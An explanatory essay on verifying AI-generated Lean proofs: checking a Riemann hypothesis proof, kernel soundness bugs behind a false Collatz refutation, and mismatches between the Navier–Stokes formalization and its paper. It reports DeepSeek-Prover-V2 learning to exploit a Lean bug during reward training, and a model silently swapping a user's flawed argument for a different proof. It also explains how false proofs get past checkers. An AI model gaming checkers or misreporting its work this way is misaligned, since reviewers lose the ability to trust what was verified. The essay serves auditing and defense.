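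Here the challenge contained all five statements. A second tool, part of a checker called con-leche, accepted the 51,692 definitions and theorems in the challenge and found that all five of Alpöge's theorems matched. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in the build with the official ones, and they were identical byte for byte.

The method depends on fixing the statement in advance. Suppose a user doesn't know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so they leave a blank for the solver to fill with "true" or "false" and ask for a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer. According to the documentation, a solver could fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself, and a person would have to look at the answer to notice.

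### Checking an inert copy

Some of the code in a Lean file runs during compilation. Tactics rely on this, but hostile code could also use it to interfere with Lean. Sutherland therefore exported the finished proof as a list of definitions, statements and proof objects, with no commands to execute. A checker can read this list on a machine that has never run Alpöge's code. The exported proof is the certificate, like a SAT solver's proof log. It fills 61.6 gigabytes, roughly one three-thousandth the size of the log for the Pythagorean triples, and compresses to 7.7 gigabytes.

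An export also lets people use checkers that share little or no code with Lean. Sutherland reported these results by the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | the compiled modules, one by one | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, written in Rust | the full export | accepted it in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, current version | the full export | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
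| lean4lean, written in Lean | the compiled modules, one by one | accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

A declaration is a single definition, theorem or axiom. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. According to Lean's website (2026), having several kernels is useful because disagreements between them reveal bugs that no single kernel would have caught.

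Two checkers, the versions of con-leche and its relative con-ron bundled with Lean 4.36, did not accept the export. Both stopped with an exit code that means "declined", because the proof uses one reflexive inductive type and these older versions did not support such types. In a reflexive inductive type, an object can contain a function that returns more objects of the same type. Neither checker had found a faulty step, so their refusal showed that they were incomplete and gave no evidence about the proof. An auditor should still look into a refusal, because the part a checker declines might be exactly the part that is wrong. In this case the newer con-leche supported the type and accepted the whole proof.

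The certification of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. According to Maier, however, the kernel was still checking the export on the morning of 22 November and the main run of Comparator had not finished, though the kernel had already accepted every module separately. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the Comparator run. The delay occurred because Lean's kernel uses only one thread at a time.

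### What still had to be trusted

Even after all these checks, someone who accepts the theorem still relies on several assumptions. The most important is that Mathlib's definitions mean what mathematicians mean by them, since every checker takes the definitions as given.

Lean's logic also has to be consistent. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with some very large sets added. A contradiction in that version would also give a contradiction in the enlarged set theory, and few mathematicians expect one there.

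The conclusion also depends on the checkers and computers having worked correctly, although a bug in one checker would matter only if all the others had accepted the same faulty step. Rubinstein repeated the main checks on servers at the University of Waterloo and got the same result.

Users don't have to trust the program that exported the solution. If it had garbled the proof, the checkers would have rejected the result, unless the garbled version was still a valid proof of the same statement. Exporting the challenge needs more care, because an error there could change the theorem being checked. Comparator's documentation also warns users not to compile the solution before preparing the challenge, because hostile code could alter the challenge file.

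Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model had found the proof. Readers don't have to rely on the agent's report of the results, because Sutherland published the exported files, their digital fingerprints and the commands for repeating the check. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche without any AI system, and on 64 threads it takes less than four minutes.

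### Truth before understanding

Two days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Alpöge and his collaborators had announced two results about the equations of fluid motion on the same day. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked all three results by how well mathematicians had digested them, and put this proof last. The first fluid result had a proof that people could read, and the second had a rough paper whose strategy was broadly clear.

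Many mathematicians think such a proof leaves work unfinished. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI models could solve major open problems, but described solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the main goal of conceptual understanding. Famous problems are useful landmarks because solving them has usually required a new idea, which other mathematicians then explain and simplify until students can learn it. The signatories feared that AI companies would optimize for solving problems and produce verdicts of "true" or "false" faster than anyone could learn from them.

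The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had raised a similar doubt in March, in *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He was not sure what formal proofs add besides certainty, and asked whether a Lean proof of P ≠ NP would satisfy readers who could not understand it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered the medalists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. The comparison is imperfect because the people who wrote those pages generally understood their own parts,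 while no human was an expert on some parts of Alpöge's proof when it appeared.

It is still useful to establish first whether a proof is correct. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Although the draft was written for human readers, its length made it hard for them to tell whether it was right.

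Others can also use a certified theorem before they understand its proof. Robin's inequality is one example. It states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than

e^γ · n · log log n

where γ is again Euler's constant. Mathematicians had long known that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Maier, volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization to get a Lean proof of the inequality, and it passed a full Comparator run within two days.

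### Shortening and mapping the argument

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The new proof had to pass its own checks against the same statements, so a mistake in the rewriting could not go undetected just because the first proof had passed. Rubinstein reports that Comparator accepted the compact edition after five hours, with all six kernels in agreement, including con-ron and both settings of Lean's own kernel. Anyone waiting for the long run to finish no longer needed its result to accept the theorems.

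A shorter proof is easier to check but not necessarily easy to follow. For readers who want the ideas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links them to 107 places in the Lean code. The outline has three stages:

1. Take a sum over the primes and their powers up to x, and subtract its expected size. The proof shows that certain combinations of such sums stay below roughly the square root of x throughout long ranges, which run from some number Y to Y^(3/2).
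2. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would make these sums too large somewhere in such a range. There is therefore no zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero s with another at 1 − s. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line.

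The last two stages use familiar methods, and separate kernel checks confirm that the bound in the first stage implies the hypothesis. A mathematician can study that deduction while relying on Lean for the bound. Nearly all of the difficulty is in proving the bound, for which Alpöge and Claude used chains of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the argument for the zeta function alone, with the help of Claude and two other AI models. The first draft, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from results in the literature. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

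## The false refutation of the Collatz conjecture: errors in the checker

Several separate programs checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, partly because Lean's kernel had accepted an invalid proof four months earlier. The computer scientist Ramana Kumar had produced that proof, a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, with the help of AI and published it on 25 July 2026. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

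The conjecture is about a simple procedure. Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then do the same to the result. Starting from 6, this gives

6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1

The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Extensive testing has found no exception, as Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?*

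An exception could take two forms. The sequence might enter a loop that does not include 1, and the numbers in the loop would be a certificate that anyone could check. Negative numbers, which the conjecture excludes, show what this would look like: −5 leads to −14, −7, −20, −10 and back to −5. Or the sequence might grow without limit. Proving that would require a general argument, because a list of the first million terms would not be enough.

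Kumar's proof did not refute the Collatz conjecture. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, a statement that by definition has no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone who gets a kernel to accept a proof of it can prove anything, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, Gopinathan reported the error the same day, and Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later.

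### The missing check

The error was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. Users define an inductive type by listing its constructors, which are the ways to make an object of that type. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if its definition places it inside another type. For example, we can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees attached, so the type of trees appears inside a type of lists.

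To check such a definition, the kernel first removes the nesting. It creates an auxiliary type, "list of trees", with its own constructors, and checks trees and lists of trees as two types that refer to each other. It then translates the results back to the original definition.

Some types have a phantom parameter, which their constructors never mention. For example, a type of labeled boxes might have two parameters, a number and the type of the contents. If its only constructor takes the contents and makes a box, the number is just a label. When the definition of a tree uses a box labeled 5 with a tree inside, the auxiliary type is "box containing a tree", without the 5. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the 5. Someone could therefore replace the 5 with an expression that broke Lean's typing rules, and de Moura explains that such an expression could make the kernel accept a proof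 of `False`.

Users were unlikely to trigger this error by accident. They write definitions in a convenient notation, which a program called the elaborator translates into the kernel's language. The elaborator checks these parameters, so it would have rejected the bad expression. To exploit the error, someone had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The restriction would also make soundness depend on the elaborator, which Lean's designers deliberately left out of the trusted base.

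### How the same proof passed nanoda

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, did check the parameter that Lean's kernel overlooked. But older versions had an unrelated error in how they checked projections. A projection extracts one part of a compound object, such as the first coordinate of a pair, and includes the name of the type that the object should have. These versions did not verify that name. They inspected the expression in Kumar's proof that Lean's kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted it.

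| Checker | Inspected the phantom parameter | Verified the type name in projections | Kumar's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before 28 July | no | yes | accepted |
| nanoda before its fix | yes | no | accepted |
| nanoda after its fix | yes | yes | rejected |

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda error, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore have rejected the proof on the day Kumar published it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested instead that AI models had recently become strong enough to find errors of this kind.

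The recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs did not help either. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the error could be exploited even in a proof that went through Comparator, the tool that compares a submitted theorem with a trusted statement. Comparator had protected users against another kernel error, which Patrick Hulin found with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and Lean fixed on 22 July (Lean, 2026). To exploit Hulin's error, a hostile program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and Comparator keeps them apart. This separation does not help when the kernel's own rules are incomplete, as they were here.

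### More errors

Other searches in 2026 also found errors. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of `False`, and found seven in the proof assistant Rocq and two in nanoda, but none in Lean's official kernel. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to examine Lean's kernel. The system found more bugs, which the developers fixed in six code changes.

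De Moura published a second postmortem, about the hunt for soundness bugs, on 24 August. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026), he called AI agents "very effective at finding vulnerabilities" in Lean, including its kernel.

Stérin's search found no errors in the official kernel, yet Hulin, Kumar and Selsam all found errors there, so a failed search is not proof of soundness. An independent checker is useful because its errors differ from the kernel's, but Stérin's result also shows that it is not necessarily more reliable than the kernel.

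### The dispute over stored proofs

De Moura argues that the Collatz episode does not discredit independent checking, because the false proof depended on two distinct errors in two programs. A user with current versions of both would have been safe. Paulson had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion two days earlier. He thinks systems that store whole proofs for other programs to check tend to have complicated kernels, which makes errors more likely.

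Paulson compares this to towing a spare car on a trailer in case of a breakdown. The trailer's weight makes the car break down, and then the spare doesn't work either. He points out that rumor blamed nested inductive types for the Lean error, and that several errors in Rocq came from pattern matching in recursive functions, which its kernel also handles. HOL Light and Isabelle keep such features outside the kernel and build them from simpler principles. Paulson calls this "honest toil", a phrase Bertrand Russell contrasted with the "theft" of postulating what one wants.

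Isabelle can define the even numbers using only its existing axioms. Take the operation that turns any set S into the set containing 0 and every number n + 2 for which n is in S. The even numbers are the smallest set that this operation leaves unchanged. Isabelle can prove that this set exists and has the properties users expect. If the program that constructs the proof has a bug, the construction fails, but it cannot produce a false theorem. Recursive functions take more work, which Paulson likens to breaking rocks. In the 1980s he derived a large class of them within an existing type theory, but a later paper mistakenly credited him with extending the theory.

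But storing proofs does not require a large kernel. Adams recorded the steps of the main part of Flyspeck in a file that other programs could check, and HOL Light's kernel stayed small. The richer logic of Lean and Rocq seems to affect kernel size more. Paulson says he is not sure why such logics cannot derive features like recursion from a more basic system, but he suspects a technical reason.

Breitner has since done something similar for Lean. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a tool, announced on 17 August, that can construct any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and prove the rules for computing with the constructed types as ordinary theorems. This is close to Paulson's honest toil, but Lean's kernel normally applies these rules automatically, whereas the construction only provides equations that a proof must use explicitly. Lean distinguishes these two kinds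 of equality, and Breitner wanted to translate proofs into a logic that does not.

Paulson also wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. On 1 August de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the kernel mistakes Selsam had found.

This is good evidence that a second checker can block false proofs that the first would accept. But it is not quite the case Paulson was asking for, because Selsam was already searching for errors, so nanoda's rejection did not alert anyone to a bad proof. A stronger example would be a proof that people believed until an independent checker rejected it. Kumar's proof might have been one if it had been checked with a newer copy of nanoda.

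### How much a second checker adds

How much a second checker helps depends on the generator. If two checkers each accept one faulty proof in a million and their errors are unrelated, an accidental mistake would get past both about once in a trillion times. But a generator with copies of both can search each one separately for an error, which would take about a million tries per checker. It must then combine the two errors in one proof, as Kumar's proof did. The work of getting a faulty proof past both checkers may therefore be closer to the sum of the two searches than to their product.

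Using more checkers still helps, because a generator must then produce a single false proof that exploits an error in every one. But the checkers must be independent. Lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself, had the same error as the official kernel because its treatment of inductive types was a port of the official code. A false proof that exploited this error would have passed both.

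*Lean4Lean* (2024) acknowledges reasons not to write a truly independent checker in Lean. But Lean is designed for proving as well as programming, so people can prove theorems about a checker written in it. The published version of *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that the checker can verify all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel. When Kumar's proof appeared, the verification of lean4lean had not yet reached inductive types. De Moura thinks completing that part would have exposed the error.

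### A checker that justifies each step

Breitner did not want to wait for that project. On 30 July, while on leave, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify everything it did in a small proof system for set theory.

Lean's kernel has two basic tasks, simplifying expressions and working out their types. Breitner's idea was to interpret every Lean expression as a set. If the checker simplified an expression e to e′, it had to prove that both stood for the same set. If it decided that e had type t, it had to prove that the set for e was an element of the set for t. Errors in such a checker would be acceptable, because a small separate program would test each of its proofs. In this respect it resembled LEDA's certifying programs.

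After a few weeks, the checker could handle a sizable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. It had to build and pass around large statements about sets and repeat checks that an ordinary kernel does not need. For example, when simplifying a function applied to an argument, it had to establish again that the argument was in the function's domain. Breitner called this extra work a "certification tax" and eventually abandoned the approach. The attempt did produce the tool for constructing inductive types.

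### Con-leche and con-ron

Con-leche, the checker that later accepted the complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, relies on a proof about the whole program instead. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where types are sets, as in Harrison's proof for HOL Light. In such a model, the type `False` is the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

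This theorem covers every possible input, including files from a generator that has searched for weaknesses in con-leche. If its assumptions hold, the error rate e in the formula for an imperfect checker is zero, and it no longer matters whether the generator is honest. The proof does not slow the checker, because nobody has to rerun it for each check. On all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel, and with eight threads it finishes in about 100 seconds.

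One assumption is that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Gödel's theorem makes such an assumption unavoidable, as it did for Harrison. Bresolin and Mamino, citing earlier work, write in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that matching Lean's logic requires adding infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals to standard set theory. These are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. The consistency assumption is probably not the weakest part of the argument, though, because most of the errors found in 2026 were programming mistakes.

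Relying on con-leche's proof also means trusting Lean's official kernel, the program that checked it. In principle, the kernel could have missed a mistake in the proof. Since Claude wrote the proof, a skeptic might even worry that Claude exploited an error in the kernel. Checking the proof with nanoda as well would make either problem less likely, just as a second checker does for any other proof.

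Errors can also come from the compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a program that a computer can run. The soundness theorem describes the code's meaning in Lean's logic, but the compiled program might behave differently. The security company Trail of Bits found such a difference in a Lean function that extracts part of a string, as it explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. By its logical definition, the function should return an empty string when asked for one byte at an astronomically large position, but the compiled version returned the entire original string.

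Trail of Bits used this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's ordinary evaluation showed that the extracted string was empty, while the compiled code showed that the same string contained text, a contradiction from which any theorem follows. The error was outside the kernel. The proof used the command `native_decide`, which tells Lean to accept the result of compiled code, and this appeared as an extra axiom when the company listed the theorem's axioms. An auditor who allows only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. But con-leche is also a compiled program, so a similar mismatch could affect its result without leaving an axiom in the proof.

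Con-ron is meant to reduce that risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The Rust version does not depend on Lean's compiler or on its library for large numbers. If Lean's compiler makes con-leche accept a false proof, Rust's compiler is unlikely to cause the same mistake in con-ron.

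The two are less independent in other ways, since both depend on the same consistency proof and the same assumption about set theory, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs for both. Con-ron also requires trust in Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

Since version 4.35, Lean has included `lake check`, a command that exports a finished proof and rechecks it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do. Its `--paranoid` option runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron as well as the official kernel and a version of that kernel that is more likely to stop with an error if something corrupts its memory. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, where developers can compare them. He also mentions rumors that AI has finished the theory needed to verify lean4lean, although nobody has published it yet.

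### When passing the check earns a reward

The people who found the errors described so far were looking for them. An AI model might also learn to exploit an error because its training rewards whatever passes the checker. This happened with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a set of models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning in which the model attempted 256 problems per round, 32 times each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise, and the training made rewarded kinds of proof more likely. If a faulty pattern sometimes passed the check, the training would reinforce it just as it reinforced a valid technique, even if the model did not understand that the pattern was faulty.

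Ren and colleagues reported that their small model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 problems that the 671-billion-parameter version had not. The problems came from PutnamBench, a collection drawn from a university mathematics competition. They noticed that the small model often used certain facts about the sizes of sets, and presented this under the heading of skill discovery.

Some of the proofs relied on the bug in an old version of Lean that hid missing steps. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) reports that the model had learned a pattern that triggered the bug, and lists at least three affected proofs, two of them among the small model's PutnamBench solutions. The software around Lean's kernel had failed to display a message. The kernel itself had not accepted a proof of a false statement, and nobody could use the apparent theorems to prove anything else. But the training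 and evaluation relied on the surrounding software, so the effect on the model was the same as if the kernel had been wrong.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how often this happened. They tested the small DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems using two methods. In one, the model wrote complete proofs independently. In the other, a search program broke problems into smaller steps and used Lean's verdicts to decide which steps to pursue. They then listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled and removed the proofs that depended on `sorry`.

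| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Removed by the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Complete proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 43% |

With more attempts, both methods produced more valid and more invalid solutions, and the search produced more of both than independent attempts did. The model already produced invalid proofs without the search, so Vamshi and Yang do not attribute this behavior to the search. They suggest that searching may give such a model more chances to succeed with a bad proof. The same audit found no proofs of this kind from two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, so training against Lean does not always lead to them.

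Their simple audit would not have been enough for Kumar's proof. It could identify proofs whose list of axioms showed an unfinished step, but Kumar's proof exploited an error in the kernel. In November, Kevin Buzzard wrote in Xena that a paper with Lean code is not automatically correct, but that soundness bugs and reward-seeking AI do not make Lean's checks nearly worthless either. How much to trust a result depends on which checks people have run.

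Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, apart from publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky. The DeepSeek model seems to be a counterexample if "bugs in Lean" includes faulty error messages, but Breitner was discussing a narrower worry, that an agent might attack the kernel to avoid writing a difficult proof. The DeepSeek model's exploit came from repeated training and did not get past the kernel, so it does not show that agents do this, though it does show that a reward for passing a check can produce an exploit that nobody asked for.

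### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists in formal verification have publicly bet $256 on whether a more convincing false proof will appear within a year. The one betting in favor wins if someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be an exploited bug or a subtly wrong formal statement.

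Both bettors expect AI models to cheat. The one betting in favor argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces this behavior, and that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean proofs. He thinks the Collatz proof was too easy to see through, since anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. He also says Kumar used it in launching a company whose product relies on Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped write.

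The other, who writes programs that extend Lean, thinks experts would catch such a proof in time. They can examine an exported proof in several ways without running the generator's code, and an exploit that gets past the kernel may fail elsewhere. For example, if someone writes out the faulty definition in Kumar's proof as ordinary source code, the elaborator rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

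De Moura is more worried about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof. One Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines, he says, and some members of the Lean community have proposed libraries of over a billion. He says that exporting a whole project for external checkers, as is currently done, does not scale to this size. Lean's developers are therefore working on a more compact export format and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

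## The Navier–Stokes proof: whether the formal text matches the paper

A machine-checked proof can mislead even when the kernel has no errors. The formal statement may differ from the claim people care about, and the formal proof may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Both possibilities came up after OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, six weeks after the false refutation of the Collatz conjecture. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a written proof and a Lean formalization.

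The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u and the pressure p of a fluid change over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇·u = 0

The first equation is Newton's second law. Its left side is the acceleration of a bit of fluid as it moves with the flow. Its right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction (ν is the viscosity) and an outside force f, such as gravity. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so as much flows into any region as flows out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a motion that starts smoothly can break down.

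OpenAI says a fluid's speed can grow without bound in a finite time while its energy stays finite and the force on it stays smooth. The proof constructs a vortex that does this by spiraling inward, becoming narrower and faster. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the argument in 88 hours. The model GPT-6 Astra then wrote and verified the Lean version in another 17 hours.

Readers of the two texts can ask three separate questions:

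- Is the formal theorem true?
- Is it the theorem people meant?
- Is the written proof right?

In the 1990s the computer scientist Robert Pollack asked whether a machine-checked proof follows the rules of its formal system, and whether the theorem means what people take it to mean. A program can answer the first question, but only people can answer the second. Neither question covers the written proof, which Lean never checked.

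Few people seem to doubt that the formal theorem is true. Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues, all with long experience of formalization, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026) that there seemed to be little doubt the solution was correct, even though the written proof was mostly incomprehensible. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) who had asked around thought a misstated problem was more likely than a bug in Lean.

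### The Clay problem in Lean

In its official problem description, the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that, with no outside force, every suitable smooth starting velocity in infinite space leads to a smooth motion that lasts forever. Statement B is the same claim for periodic space. Statements C and D are that smooth motion can break down in these two settings when an outside force is allowed.

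OpenAI proved C and D. *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's description of the Lean code, gives C as the statement that for every positive viscosity there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.

A and C could both be true, because A concerns only fluids with no force on them. OpenAI's theorem left open whether a fluid can break down without an external force, and *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) set out criteria for a computer search for such a breakdown. Levent Alpöge and his collaborators announced one in November. Still, the forced version seems to count as the problem people meant. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

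Someone still has to compare the Lean version of C with the official one, and an episode in January showed that a formal statement of this problem can be badly wrong. A Lean repository of Millennium Prize problems already contained a version that used "or" to join a claim that smooth solutions exist and a claim that they break down. Lean users criticized that version in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, a discussion that Freeman (2026) started.

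Tomas Skrivan noticed that the existence claim required a solution's lifetime to equal infinity, although the code defined the lifetime as a real number. No real number is infinite, so no solution could qualify. Mirek Olšák had a Lean proof of this 75 minutes later.

The breakdown claim was also false. To refute it, Olšák only had to show that any solution could be replaced by one that lasts longer. The code gave each solution a region in which the equations had to hold. Its author had supplied a default region, apparently thinking that it could not then be changed, but anyone could replace it with the empty set, where every equation holds trivially. Olšák did so and added 1 to the solution's lifetime.

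Skrivan then posted a draft of a better statement. It too had a gap, because it left out a condition in the official description, that the starting velocity must itself satisfy ∇·u = 0. Suppose the fluid starts with the velocity

u(x) = x·e^(−|x|²)

which points away from the origin everywhere. This velocity is smooth and fades quickly with distance, so the draft allows it. But a smooth solution has to be incompressible at every later time, and by continuity at the start as well, and this fluid is not. No solution exists, so the draft's version of "breakdown" would be easy to prove without learning anything about fluids. About half an hour after posting the draft, Skrivan decided to write out all four statements exactly as the official description has them.

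OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so it meets this condition automatically. An auditor of statement C should check the other conditions for the same kind of mistake, one that would make the theorem easier to prove. Dropping a condition on the force would be such a mistake. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to build singularities from an infinite series of layers, but as Quanta Magazine explains, combining the layers could spoil the smoothness of the force, so their results fell short of the prize problem. Adding a condition on the *solutions* would also make C easier, because the proof would have fewer solutions to rule out. The impossible lifetime in the January version was an extreme case, since no solution could have it.

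### One theorem, two proofs

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's release, grants that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and it does not claim that the written proof is wrong. It argues that Lean's acceptance of the formal proof provides no assurance about the written one.

They begin with a small example. The theorem is that

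p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors were nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. And x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1. The user asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which makes the theorem obvious, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that "the proof" had passed would have believed a bad argument.

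A correct proof can also turn into a different correct proof. In another of their examples, the user proved that the trace of A² is nonnegative for any symmetric matrix A by first changing to a basis in which A is diagonal. The model skipped the change of basis and wrote the trace as the sum of the squares of A's entries.

We should expect this, given how a model produces such translations. The model drafts a Lean proof, Lean reports errors, and the model revises until no errors remain. To succeed, it must replace any step in the original that is wrong, and it may also replace correct steps that are awkward to formalize.

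#### Four derivatives or five

Bastounis and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper. The lemma concerns the equation Nφ = F, where N is the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) and F is a smooth function with average zero on a torus (a square whose opposite edges count as the same). The paper bounds φ and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

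It is easy to see where both numbers come from. We can write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). If F has r bounded derivatives, the wave for k has a size of at most about |k|⁻ʳ. Solving for φ can multiply that size by about |k|, because N nearly cancels some waves, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ. The lemma therefore needs the sum of

|k|^(m + 1 − r)

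over all nonzero k to be finite. In two dimensions, this happens when the exponent is less than −2. With r = m + 4 the exponent is −3, which is enough, and with r = m + 5 it is −4.

So the paper's bound appears to be right, and the Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs. This makes no difference to the final theorem, because F is smooth and has every derivative the proof needs. But a mathematician who wants to use the sharper bound elsewhere could not cite the Lean theorem for it.

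#### The pressure bound

Their other example comes from a step essential to the theorem. Constructing a solution that breaks down does not prove statement C, because the same fluid with the same force might also have a solution that stays smooth. The paper therefore proves in Lemma 10.5 that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. Part of this proof bounds the pressure's effect on w, the difference between the two velocities, in a region of radius about R.

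Let A measure how sharply w varies in that region and let B measure how large it is. With C standing for a constant, the paper's bound is

(C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]

and the Lean bound is

C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

The final terms agree once we multiply out the paper's version, but the rest differs. For fixed A and B, both bounds shrink to zero as R grows. However, the Lean bound involves A, and Bastounis and colleagues point out that we cannot use the paper's inequality between A and B to remove A.

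The two proofs also take different routes. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that recover pressure from velocity, for functions whose absolute value to the power 3/2 is integrable. The Lean proof uses only the square-integrable case, which is much easier to prove, and makes up for the weaker result by using a derivative of w. A comes from that derivative. The model probably took this route to avoid formalizing the cited theorem.

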